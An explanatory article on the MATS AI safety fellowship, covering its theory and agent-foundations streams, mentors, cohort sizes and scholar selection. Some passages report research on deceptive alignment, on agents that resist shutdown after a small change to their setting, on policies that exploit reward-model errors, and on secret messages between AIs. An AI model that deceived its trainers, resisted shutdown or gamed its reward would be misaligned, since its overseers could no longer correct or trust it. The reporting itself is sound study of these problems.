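# Agent foundations and theory streams in the MATS program

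## What is MATS, and what is a theory stream?

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It takes people mostly new to the field, gives each an experienced researcher as a mentor, and pays them to work on a research project for ten to twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs it, reports 631 participants since late 2021 on its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

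Most of the work today consists of experiments on trained AI models, but the program originally emphasized theory. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) described teaching people to do "alignment theory research" and building a community of alignment theorists in Berkeley. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Some mentors, including John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, have continued to teach theory at MATS as the program has grown. Wentworth studies the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds modelling the same world settle on much the same high-level concepts. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power.

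### What a scholar receives

MATS calls its participants fellows, though it used to call them scholars. Each fellow belongs to a stream, which consists of one or a few mentors and their fellows, who share a research agenda. MATS groups the streams into broad research areas called tracks. Its *Autumn 2026* page lists seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building.

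Mentors meet their scholars for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. That is little supervision for someone starting out, so MATS also employs research managers. They see most scholars and mentors weekly, track projects' progress and help when one gets stuck. MATS took a few years to arrive at this arrangement. In Summer 2023 it had a coaching service, Scholar Support, which 49 of the 60 scholars tried at least once. MATS reported that those who did spent an average of 3.4 hours with it over the whole program. For the next cohort, MATS replaced it with weekly check-ins and regular reports to the mentors.

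In Autumn 2026, MATS also offered scholars a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month on technical tracks. A computing budget larger than the stipend suits scholars who train and test models, but those who prove theorems have little use for it.

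Philanthropy has paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended about $1.5 million for the third cohort and about $3.4 million for the sixth and seventh, according to its *MATS Research* page.

### The phases of the program

The early program began with several weeks of preparation. Under the plan Kidd and colleagues published for Summer 2022, scholars would spend four weeks reading and discussing a research agenda for about ten hours a week, then do a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to see whether the two suited each other. If all went well, they would move to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. The following winter's cohort had six weeks online and two months in person, according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page.

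Scholars now mostly go straight into research. One exception is the stream of Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models). DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) described a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, only some of whom would go on to the main program. In other streams, scholars spend the first weeks settling on a project with their mentor. Scholars have traditionally submitted a research plan around the middle of the program and presented their results at a symposium at the end.

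Accepted scholars then continue their research in an extension phase. In spring 2024, MATS offered a four-month extension, by default in London, and acceptance depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and on securing outside funding. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports 26 scholars in one extension and 36 in the next. MATS now funds extensions of six to twelve months itself and accepts roughly 80% of those who apply.

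The longer extension matters more for theorists than for most other scholars. MATS says on its theory track page that theoretical work typically takes longer to produce results than empirical work, and that it expects many scholars to keep refining their results after the program. Ten weeks can be enough for an experiment, but it is often too short to find the right definition, prove something about it and write up the proof.

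### Cohorts

A cohort is one run of the program. MATS numbers its cohorts, so 3.0 is the main phase of the third cohort and 3.1 is its extension. The head counts below come from MATS's pages for the Summer 2022, Winter 2023, Winter 2024, Summer 2024, Winter 2025, Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 cohorts. Those for Summer 2023 come from MATS's retrospective. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Number | Season | Other labels in use | Scholars | Mentors |
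|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Pilot, from late 2021 | | — | — |
| 2.0 | Summer 2022 | | 31 | 7 |
| 3.0 | Winter 2022-23 | "Winter 2022", "Winter 2023" | 58 | 17 |
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | | 60 | 15 |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023-24 | "Winter 2023", "Winter 2024" | 63 | 20 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | | about 90 | 40 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024-25 | "Winter 2025" | about 80 | about 40 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | | 98 | 57 |
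| 9.0 | Winter 2025-26 | "Winter 2026" | — | — |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) |
| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 | | — | — |

Winter spans the new year, and people have named the same cohort after either year, so "Winter 2023" can mean either of two cohorts. SERI, the Stanford initiative that ran the early program, invited applications for a "Winter 2022 Cohort", which MATS's site now lists as Winter 2023. Kosoy, in *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, also called that cohort "Winter 2022" and used "Winter 2023" for the one a year later, which MATS's site lists as Winter 2024.

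The rows from Summer 2022 to Summer 2025 add up to about 480 scholars, but MATS gave its total as 446 when it was advertising Summer 2026. Presumably the rows count some people twice because they attended twice. Thomas Larsen, for example, worked under Wentworth in Summer 2022 and under Nate Soares the following winter.

The number of mentors has also grown faster than the number of scholars. MATS had more than four scholars per mentor in Summer 2022 and fewer than two in Summer 2025. A theorist who takes six scholars therefore accounts for a larger share of scholars than of mentors, so counting scholars and counting mentors can give different estimates of how much theory MATS supports.

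MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. The first autumn cohort began on September 28, with its main phase scheduled to end on December 4, and its extension is due to start this month. Offers for the next cohort, which runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, were due in November. MATS opens applications for Summer 2027 on December 17, and theory is still one of the seven tracks. For people who need more time than any fellowship allows, MATS has launched a Residency that supports researchers for six to 24 months.

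### What the letters stand for

The pilot was called "ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger", according to Longterm Wiki. ML stands for machine learning, and Hubinger is an alignment researcher who mentored the first scholars. By Summer 2022 the program was called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, usually preceded by the initials of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which is why many older posts call it "SERI MATS".

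The name then gained an ampersand. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues called the program "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" in their retrospective on Winter 2023-24. "Alignment theory" had described the whole program, but the ampersand made theory one of two items. MATS kept this name for some time after becoming an independent nonprofit in the summer of 2024. The name still appeared in Nanda's announcement, which DMANET carried in November 2025.

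MATS now appears to stand for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security". The *SERI MATS* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives this name, but MATS's own home page does not confirm it. The home page uses only "MATS Program" and "MATS Research", although it describes the organization's fields as "AI alignment, transparency, and security", which accounts for every letter except the M. Either way, the name no longer includes the word "theory". That alone is weak evidence about the research, since organizations rename themselves for many reasons.

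### Theory streams and empirical streams

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, how they reason and choose, and how they can be trusted. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts toward some end, such as a person or a chess program. Researchers ask what distinguishes a system that pursues a goal from one that merely behaves in a regular way, and how a reasoner should form beliefs about a world that includes the reasoner and is far too large for it to model in full. Abram Demski, who leads the 2026 agent foundations stream, studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

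The main work of a theory stream is definitions, proofs and conceptual analysis, while that of an empirical stream is experiments on trained models. MATS advises applicants whose primary tool is machine-learning engineering to choose the empirical track, its largest. The tracks also reflect a disagreement about what researchers can learn from today's models. The empirical track is based on the assumption that progress comes from working with real systems. MATS describes the theory track as a bet that more experiments of the same kind will not settle some of the hardest questions about agency and trust, and that the mathematics and philosophy will matter once AI systems are much more capable.

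Two projects from Winter 2023-24, both in the catalogue of research that MATS keeps for that cohort, make the contrast concrete.

Ali Cataltepe worked with Kosoy on how an agent can learn how its environment works when the environment is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that moves from one to another as inputs arrive. Earlier learning algorithms need time that grows with the number of states, which can be huge even when the machine has a short description. For example, the rule "accept any string of 0s and 1s whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1" fits on one line, but a deterministic automaton that applies it has to keep track of the last twenty symbols, which takes $2^{20}$ states, or about a million.

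Cataltepe and Kosoy wanted to measure an automaton's complexity by how briefly it can be described, rather than by how many states it has. They defined a language for assembling automata out of parts, using string diagrams, a notation of boxes and wires from category theory (the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together). They added complexity limits to this language and proved some elementary results about what a deterministic class of these "string machines" can express and how long it takes to run. One string machine can build another while running, so they also looked for conditions that keep the running time polynomial, meaning no faster-growing than some fixed power of the problem's size. The work produced definitions and theorems and didn't involve training a model.

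Language models that grade texts tend to score their own writing above other texts that human readers consider just as good. Arjun Panickssery's project, with Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, investigated whether models do this because they recognize their own work. The three researchers found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models to a meaningful degree, without special training. When the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further), the models' bias toward their own text grew linearly with their ability to recognize it. In controlled experiments, the researchers found no simple alternative explanation.

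A scholar running an experiment of this kind can learn quickly that it has failed. A theorist's failures are harder to see because, as MATS tells applicants, finding the right formalization is part of the job, and a definition can look fine for weeks before it turns out to lead nowhere. By August 2026, MATS had recorded 449 citations for the paper on self-recognition and three for the one on string machines. Far more people work on language models than on string machines, so the gap reflects the size of the two audiences at least as much as the worth of the two papers.

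### Two ways of counting theory

How much theory there is at MATS depends on how one defines theory, and the track labels do not settle the question. MATS describes only Demski's stream as agent foundations on its theory-track page. The page also lists the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, and a stream on the moral status of AI systems. Both are clearly theoretical, though neither is agent foundations. Other entries are more mixed. One applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and is for people who will also run experiments. Another includes building security benchmarks, and two more deal with interpretability methods and with improving collective human reasoning.

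A narrow count of theory streams includes only agent foundations, while a broad count includes every stream whose work is mainly theoretical, whatever its subject. The theory-track page lists one stream by the narrow count and seven by the broad count, using MATS's own classification. Leaving out the mixed cases could reduce the broad count to as few as three.

The narrow count is safer for comparisons over time because MATS keeps changing its tracks. It had five in Summer 2025 and has seven now, and in Winter 2024-25 it grouped agent foundations with several related subjects under "AI agency". A change in a track's percentage can therefore come from new labels as easily as from new research. However, the narrow count misses theorists like those at the Alignment Research Center, whose mathematical work goes by another name.

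## Which theorists led MATS streams from 2021 to 2025?

Evan Hubinger was the program's only mentor in late 2021. A year later, SERI announced at least six theorists for a single cohort. From 2024 on, it is hard to tell who the theorists were.

MATS's announcements don't reliably show who led streams. For Winter 2023-24, MATS published what it called a final selection of mentors, but three people on that list are missing from the later retrospective, and Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored that winter, joined too late to be listed. The table therefore separates mentors confirmed by later records from those who appear only in an announcement. It leaves out shard theory, cooperative AI, singular learning theory and Hubinger's streams after 2022, all of which mix theory with experiments.

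| Cohort | Confirmed by later records | Announced only |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, from late 2021 | Evan Hubinger | — |
| Summer 2022 | Hubinger, John Wentworth | Stuart Armstrong |
| Winter 2022-23 | Wentworth, Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy | Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman, Andrew Critch, Richard Ngo |
| Summer 2023 | Wentworth, Hebbar | — |
| Winter 2023-24 | Kosoy, David Dalrymple | — |
| Summer 2024 | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Sahil K, Sophie Libkind | — |
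| Winter 2024-25 | — | Michael Cohen |
| Summer 2025 | unknown | unknown |
| Winter 2025-26 | unknown | possibly Abram Demski and Ngo |

### The pilot and the first summer

The pilot began as a six-week trial, which SERI announced on December 5, 2021, in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. SERI wanted more people to work on alignment theory. The organizers used "theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper Hubinger co-wrote about whether a trained model might itself start pursuing a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded.

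Participants in the first theory stream spent ten hours a week on Hubinger's reading list. Each then took an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, and wrote a clearer and longer version. SERI planned to publish ten to fifteen of these within two weeks. Hubinger would judge them and decide who went on to two months of original research on a problem from a list he had drawn up.

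Kidd and colleagues announced six mentors for Summer 2022, including Hubinger, Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong. Wentworth's stream, on the natural abstraction hypothesis, ran in that cohort and the next two.

Less is known about Armstrong's stream than about the other early ones. SERI announced him as a mentor for that summer and again for the winter, when it also named Rebecca Gorman, his co-founder at the company Aligned AI. There, they studied how an AI should extend a goal to situations that its training examples don't cover. Suppose every smiling face in a set of photographs has the word "happy" printed across it. A system trained on those photographs can't tell whether it should look for the smile or the word, and it will sometimes be wrong if it picks one without flagging the ambiguity. The stream presumably covered the same subject, if it ran. None of the alumni featured in MATS's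 *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* names Armstrong as a mentor, though that page covers only a small fraction of alumni.

### Soares, Hebbar and the winter of 2022-23

The Winter 2022-23 cohort offered the widest choice of theorists of any cohort whose mentors are known. SERI announced 17 mentors, including Wentworth, Kosoy, Soares, Hebbar, Critch, Ngo, Armstrong and Gorman. The final group also had 17 mentors, but it included Lee Sharkey, who was not on the announced list, so at least one announced mentor must have dropped out.

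In their retrospective on Summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues list Wentworth and Hebbar among the mentors returning from that winter. Thomas Larsen's time with Soares confirms that Soares was a mentor, and MATS later described Kosoy as a returning mentor. There is no similar confirmation for Critch, Ngo, Armstrong or Gorman.

Soares headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on agent foundations for years and had become very pessimistic about solving alignment in time. He and Hebbar used the same application questions, which Hebbar had developed. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* (October 2022) lists the questions in full, and they are the best available evidence of what the two mentors cared about and how they worked. MIRI considered the harder questions to be research problems and offered prizes, likely around $5,000,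 for excellent answers.

Applicants had to attempt at least one of two hard problems. The problem about existing proposals went roughly like this:

1. Choose a proposal for aligning AI, such as debate (in which AI systems argue and a human judges), and a specific task. One suggested task was guarding a diamond in a room against robbers and drones.
2. Describe the training process in as much concrete detail as possible.
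3. Take two or three arguments from a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, of reasons to expect AI to end in catastrophe. Work out what each one means for this proposal, whether it is valid, and what exactly would go wrong during training.
4. Look for loopholes in the arguments themselves.
5. Suggest a change that gets around one of the arguments. If the change fails, decide whether more brainstorming could rescue it or whether some obstacle defeats every idea of that kind.

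An optional last part asked applicants for the broadest class of proposals that their objections ruled out. A mathematician might treat a failed proof the same way, since the failure is more useful if it shows that a whole approach can't work. The question also fits MIRI's view that most alignment proposals fail for the same few reasons. A skeptic of that view might object that starting from Yudkowsky's list tilts the exercise toward pessimism, though applicants were asked to attack the list as well as the proposal.

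In the other hard problem, applicants had to describe a scheme that would produce an AI with the goal of maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe, a much simpler stand-in for human values. They could assume a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Ideally, they would write the scheme in detailed pseudocode, because descriptions in words often hide the difficult parts. They also had to write down every difficulty they noticed and every idea that failed.

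The problem is hard even with unlimited computing power, and even though diamond, unlike human values, has an exact physical description. If the computer searches every possible plan for the one that makes a diamond detector give the highest reading, it will find plans that tamper with the detector. If it instead learns a model of the world and looks for plans that increase the diamond in the model, someone has to identify the diamond in that model, and a model found by brute-force search may not contain anything recognizable as a carbon atom. Wentworth's hypothesis is directly relevant because diamond would be much easier to find in a model that shares our concepts.

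The remaining questions were about reading and argument. One required a summary of a research agenda in 100 words or fewer, and another 100 words on what would have to be true of the world for the agenda to work. Wentworth's agenda was among the options. Another question required an analysis of a single point in Yudkowsky's list or in the replies to it.

The exercises show what kind of thinking Soares and Hebbar wanted, but not how they spent their time with scholars. Hebbar, but not Soares, mentored again in Summer 2023. MATS's *Winter 2024* seems to credit Hebbar as a fellow, rather than a mentor, on a paper about making language models more robust to persistent harmful behavior, which is experimental work.

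### Kosoy returns and Dalrymple joins

Summer 2023 had fewer theorists. Kosoy and Soares were both absent, and none of the five new mentors led an agent foundations stream. A mentor on the final list of 15 may not have had a stream, since Rocket and colleagues report that one unnamed mentor found no applicant good enough and took nobody.

Kosoy returned in Winter 2023-24, but Wentworth did not. Kosoy is the only mentor in MATS's *Agent Foundations* stream, where researchers study whether they can find a robust mathematical description of agents and use it to build provably aligned AI. Her own approach to that question is the learning-theoretic agenda.

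David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", was one of 16 new mentors in winter 2023-24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) lists "Provable AI Safety", an agenda that matches his work, among that winter's research agendas. Dalrymple also became a programme director at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and wrote *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind its programme on safety by design.

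The approach needs a mathematical model of the part of the world where an AI will act, a formal statement of what counts as safe there, and a proof that the AI's actions meet the statement. For an AI that controls a power grid, engineers would model the grid and specify that the voltage must stay within certain limits. The AI would then have to supply its control program with a proof that, in the model, the chance of breaking the limits is below some tiny number. A short, simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The weak point is the model, because the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a storm. For goals broader than steady voltage, it is also unclear who could write the safety statement.

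The number of scholars who worked on this at MATS is also unclear. The retrospective lists 23 mentors but elsewhere gives the total as 20, so a few may have had no scholars. MATS's catalogue of the cohort's research includes Kosoy's paper on string machines but nothing by Dalrymple.

### After the rosters run out

MATS's Summer 2024 page still shows "Coming soon" instead of a list of streams. Most of what is known about those streams comes from individual scholars' profiles.

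According to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen mentored Rapoport, a mathematician who studied natural latents using category theory and computational tests. Natural latents were by then the mathematical form of Wentworth's natural abstractions, so the cohort included work on Wentworth's agenda under another mentor. Benson-Tilsen came from the same circle as the earlier theorists and had written a well-known paper with Critch, Soares and others on how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

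Matthew Farr's mentors were Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute, which specializes in applied category theory. According to MATS's *Matthew Farr*, his subject is "substrate-flexible risk" and what it implies for interpretability. Roughly, the worry is that safety tools inspect one kind of machinery, such as a neural network's weights, while a capable AI may be able to do its dangerous reasoning elsewhere.

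In autumn 2024, MATS listed Alex Turner, Alex Cloud, Andi Peng, Andreea Bobu, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Michael Cohen as mentors for the "Agency" track of its Winter 2024-25 program. Neither Wentworth nor Kosoy was among them. Cohen, then at a Berkeley center for AI research, was probably the closest to agent foundations, since he had written formal arguments about how advanced agents would treat their own rewards. The track's description covers optimal agents, how agents interact and how to align them with one another, which is broad enough to include a lot of experimental work.

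The theory mentors for Summer 2025 and Winter 2025-26 are unknown. The winter cohort had more than 50 mentors and 87 fellows. By December 2025, MATS listed streams led by Abram Demski and Richard Ngo on its site, but these may be for Summer 2026, since it was already recruiting for that cohort. Ngo's stream, at least, is clearly theoretical. On the MATS page *Richard Ngo*, he invites "theoretically-inclined scholars" to help build a theory of coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, and describes the work as abstract, philosophical and exploratory.

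MATS's labels aren't enough to identify the theorists. MATS also applies "Agent Foundations", along with five other labels, to Peter Henderson of Princeton, but the questions on its page *Peter Henderson* include how to measure the uneven abilities of AI models and what this unevenness means for jailbreaks.

### Deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. When Hubinger and others first described the problem, no one had a model that could do this, so the work consisted of arguments about what training would favor and why.

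Hubinger's stream also produced formal work. Johannes Treutlein, his scholar in Summer 2022, worked with him on how to safely use models that only predict, and then published a paper on getting honest predictions when a prediction can change the outcome. The usual way to get honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Such a rule can stop rewarding honesty if people act on the forecast, which can change the outcome.

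For example, suppose the chance of a bank run is $0.2 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the probability that a forecaster announces, and the penalty is the squared error. If the forecaster announces 50%, the chance is 50%, so the forecast is accurate and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it announces 0%, the chance is 20%, so it knows the forecast is wrong, but the expected penalty is only 0.20.

In the next cohort MATS called this the "Deceptive AI stream", and its scholars had begun to work on other topics. Marius Hobbhahn published on the inner workings of neural networks. In Summer 2023 Nina Panickssery worked under Hubinger on steering the language model Llama 2 by altering its internal activations. By Winter 2024-25 MATS had placed Hubinger under Evaluations, the testing of trained models. In about three years, the program's first theory mentor had moved to empirical work on much the same question,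 which he could by then test on models.

### Singular learning theory

Jesse Hoogland, another scholar from the Deceptive AI stream, returned as a mentor in Winter 2023-24, the same winter in which the mathematician Daniel Murfet joined. Both work on singular learning theory, which explains why models with very many parameters can still learn simple solutions. Its central formula is

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

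Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average error of a solution, and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. Bayesian learning favors solutions with a low $F_n$, so if two solutions have the same error, it favors the one with the smaller $\lambda$.

In an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be smaller, because many different parameter settings can do exactly the same thing. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by $ab$ and the right answer is always zero. Any setting with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is perfect, and $\lambda$ is ½, compared with 1 for an ordinary model with two parameters.

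Alongside this theory, researchers run experiments in which they estimate $\lambda$ for real networks during training and look for sudden changes in what a network has learned. A scholar could work on either the theory or the experiments for a whole cohort.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is the hypothesis that training an agent with reward gives it many separate drives, activated by different situations, rather than a desire for reward itself. For instance, a network trained in mazes where the cheese is always near the top right corner may acquire one drive toward cheese and another toward the corner.

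Team Shard's research is mostly experimental, although the hypothesis behind it is conceptual. Turner and Cloud lead the team and have had scholars since Winter 2022-23. A typical product is gradient routing, a training method that lets chosen data change only chosen parts of a network. Researchers can use it to confine an unwanted ability to one part of the network and then remove it.

### Cooperative AI

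Cooperative AI is about how AI systems can avoid conflict with each other. MATS's two *Cooperative AI* mentors did very different things. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk offered game theory. His subjects included commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a tough demand before the other can, and safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that leave both sides better off than a conflict would, without changing their relative bargaining power.

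Two AI systems might fight over something worth 100. The fight would leave one with 60 and the other with 40, and would cost each of them 30. If they agree in advance to take 60 and 40 without fighting, each is better off by 30 and neither becomes easier to exploit. The difficulty is knowing when agents would want such an agreement. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a MATS mentor in three cohorts, had found sufficient conditions. DiGiovanni wanted scholars to work out how those conditions might fail and what it would take for AI systems like today's to meet them.

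The other mentor, Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, worked on learning and security in systems of several AIs, including secret messages between them. In Summer 2024 he mentored Anish Mudide, who, according to MATS's *Anish Mudide*, designed a more efficient version of a tool for interpreting language models. Unlike DiGiovanni's stream, which was clearly theory, this project was not theoretical.

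### Theorems from other streams

Some of the most formal work of these years was done under mentors who are not usually considered agent foundations theorists. Evan Ryan Gunter and Yevgeny Liokumovich worked with Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind on whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a slightly different one. They proved that it will in certain cases, under a suitable measure of the difference between settings. They also found natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down.

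Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas worked with the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso to study training on human feedback, where the reward is only an estimate of what people want. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the estimate. The three researchers proved that if very large errors are common enough, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. They then measured real reward models and found milder errors, for which the penalty works.

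## How were scholars selected and matched with theory mentors?

Until 2026, theorists at MATS largely chose their own scholars. People applied to a named mentor and answered that mentor's questions, and the mentor picked the best applicants for a limited number of places. MATS now screens applicants centrally first, but the mentors in each stream still rank the people they want.

### Applying to a mentor

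In its call for Winter 2022-23, SERI asked applicants to choose a stream and send a résumé with written answers to the mentor's questions. They could apply to several streams, each of which would consider them independently, but SERI warned that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. It also warned that the questions, which included Soares and Hebbar's diamond problem, could be quite hard. Applicants had a month to answer, and decisions were due nine days after the deadline. People could also apply without a mentor by sending their own research proposal, though SERI expected to be pickier about those applications.

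Mentors chose their scholars, but MATS's executives decided how many each mentor could take. According to Rocket and colleagues, money was short in Summer 2023, so the executives gave out places one by one, up to the maximum each mentor wanted, wherever they thought another scholar would add the most. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. A theory stream could therefore be small even if plenty of good people had applied to it. Places were still short for Winter 2024-25, when 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 scholars and MATS expected to take 80, according to *MATS mentor selection*.

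MATS made its applications hard for two main reasons. It believed a few exceptional scholars would account for most of the program's impact, so it wanted to distinguish the best applicants from the merely good ones. Mentors also had little time. Rocket and colleagues report that 95% of the mentors MATS surveyed about Winter 2023-24 said an additional scholar would have reduced progress on their own projects. MATS therefore chose to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one, and it accepted that hard questions would deter some promising people.

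MATS let mentors choose scholars because it considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. This argument is especially strong for agent foundations, a field so small that few other people could have assessed applicants' answers. But mentors may favor people who already think like them, and no one else was checking for that.

### How many got in

MATS accepted about a third of applicants to its Summer 2022 cohort. A year later, it admitted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) to the training phase. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 0%, for a mentor who found no applicant good enough, to 31%. In Winter 2023-24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and mentors' rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

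Rocket and colleagues don't name the mentors behind these extremes, so their figures don't show whether theorists were stricter than experimentalists. A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove high standards, because the rate depends on the number of places and applicants. A mentor with one place and 38 applicants can accept at most 2.6% of them, while one with five places and 15 applicants can accept up to 33%, even if both apply the same standard.

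Most of the later figures come from an unsigned public analysis of selection data, apparently by MATS (2026), dated May 10 and meant to inform the design of the autumn process. One part of it, MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, provides the application counts in the table below for Summer 2024 to Winter 2025-26. For those four cohorts, the last column is the number of scholars divided by the number of completed applications, so it is only approximate.

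| Cohort | Applications | Admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 8% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 878 | about 80 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% |
| Winter 2025-26 | 1,296 | 87 | 7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 (offers) | 6% |

Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2026, applications grew almost fivefold, while the number of places nearly doubled. Reading every application had become a lot of work for mentors whose time was already the program's scarcest resource.

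Selection sometimes continued after admission. In Summer 2023, two mentors made a second cut after the training phase, and 60 of the 69 trainees went on to the research phase. Scholars who wanted an extension then went through another review, which 25 of 33 passed. The review included a grade for their research plan, which had to describe a threat from AI, explain how the research would help and set out a project with specific, measurable goals. Such goals may have been hard to set for theorists who were still looking for the right definition.

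Matches weren't always final either. Scholars occasionally switched streams during the program when another mentor suited them better.

### What Kosoy asked for

Kosoy's stream in Winter 2023-24 is the clearest example of what a mathematical theorist wanted. MATS listed three kinds of research experience on the stream's page:

- proving difficult original theorems
- turning a vague or informal idea into something rigorous
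- searching the literature for earlier work and filling gaps in one's own knowledge

Applicants also needed a background in the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. The last two deal with abstract spaces, including spaces whose points are functions or probability distributions, and Kosoy's theory uses such spaces heavily. Applicants earned bonus points for background in seven other fields, including statistical learning theory, game theory and category theory. Kosoy also wanted people who had written mathematics in a crisp academic style.

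These requirements were demanding for someone new to AI safety. A student can finish a mathematics degree without proving an original theorem, so the first requirement alone favored people with doctoral-level research experience.

The second requirement is harder to check from a résumé. Suppose someone proposes that a good agent eventually learns how its world works. A natural way to make this precise is to compare the agent's score after $T$ rounds with the best score that any strategy could have achieved in the same world, and to require the average gap per round to shrink to zero:

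$$\frac{\text{best}(T) - \text{agent}(T)}{T} \to 0$$

The requirement should hold in every world the agent might be in, since the agent doesn't know which one it's in.

No agent can meet this reasonable-looking definition, as an example with two buttons shows. The agent must press one of them in the first round. In one possible world, the left button gives a point per round forever, and the right button gives nothing and ends the game. In another, the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses the left button does perfectly in the first world but gets nothing in the second, where the gap between its score and the best possible score stays at one point per round however long the game lasts. Pressing the right button has the same problem, and choosing at random only halves the expected gap. The mathematician now has to rule out irreversible mistakes, assume that the agent knows something about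 its world in advance, or give up the definition. Someone who likes well-posed problems may find this kind of work maddening.

Kosoy's selection questions were a set of at least three mathematical problems that applicants had to solve. The stream's page only links to the problems, which no longer appear to be public. After applications closed, one reader asked her online for a short overview of the intended approaches. The reader said they could probably "cobble together some tedious proofs" for the first and third problems, without much transferable insight, but had no method for the second. They were also curious about what knowledge or skill the questions were meant to verify.

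The question is a good one because correct proofs can show very different things about the people who wrote them. For example, a standard puzzle (not one of Kosoy's) asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A patient solver could check every possible arrangement and find that none works. A better solver would notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Both proofs are valid, but only the second helps with other boards. If Kosoy wanted the second kind of solver, she would have had to look at how applicants reached their answers as well as whether they were right.

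Her standards hadn't changed much two years later, when she planned her own mentorship program outside MATS. In *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) again required original theorems and planned to send applicants a test with several mathematics problems. She planned to accept two to four people and expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science, though she didn't require credentials. She described early interest as modest and asked people who had decided against applying why. One reader wanted to see the list of projects first because applying would take a fair amount of time, and Kosoy added some examples. The program didn't run that year because she couldn't get funding.

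### Testing programmers and testing theorists

Mentors of empirical streams could use a ready-made test. For Winter 2023-24, MATS hired a company called CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming ability. The budget covered tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. Of the scholars MATS accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Some people with perfect scores didn't get in, and one mentor who had rejected such an applicant later wished for scholars with more programming experience.

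A standard test like CodeSignal saves mentors a lot of marking, but this one may not have measured what mattered. According to the MATS analysis, CodeSignal scores predicted who got in across three later cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one roughly 70% to 78% of the time. But the scores had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the scholars. This may be partly because mentors rated only admitted scholars. If most of them could already program well, small differences in their scores wouldn't matter much, and the test could still have been useful for keeping out people who couldn't program at all.

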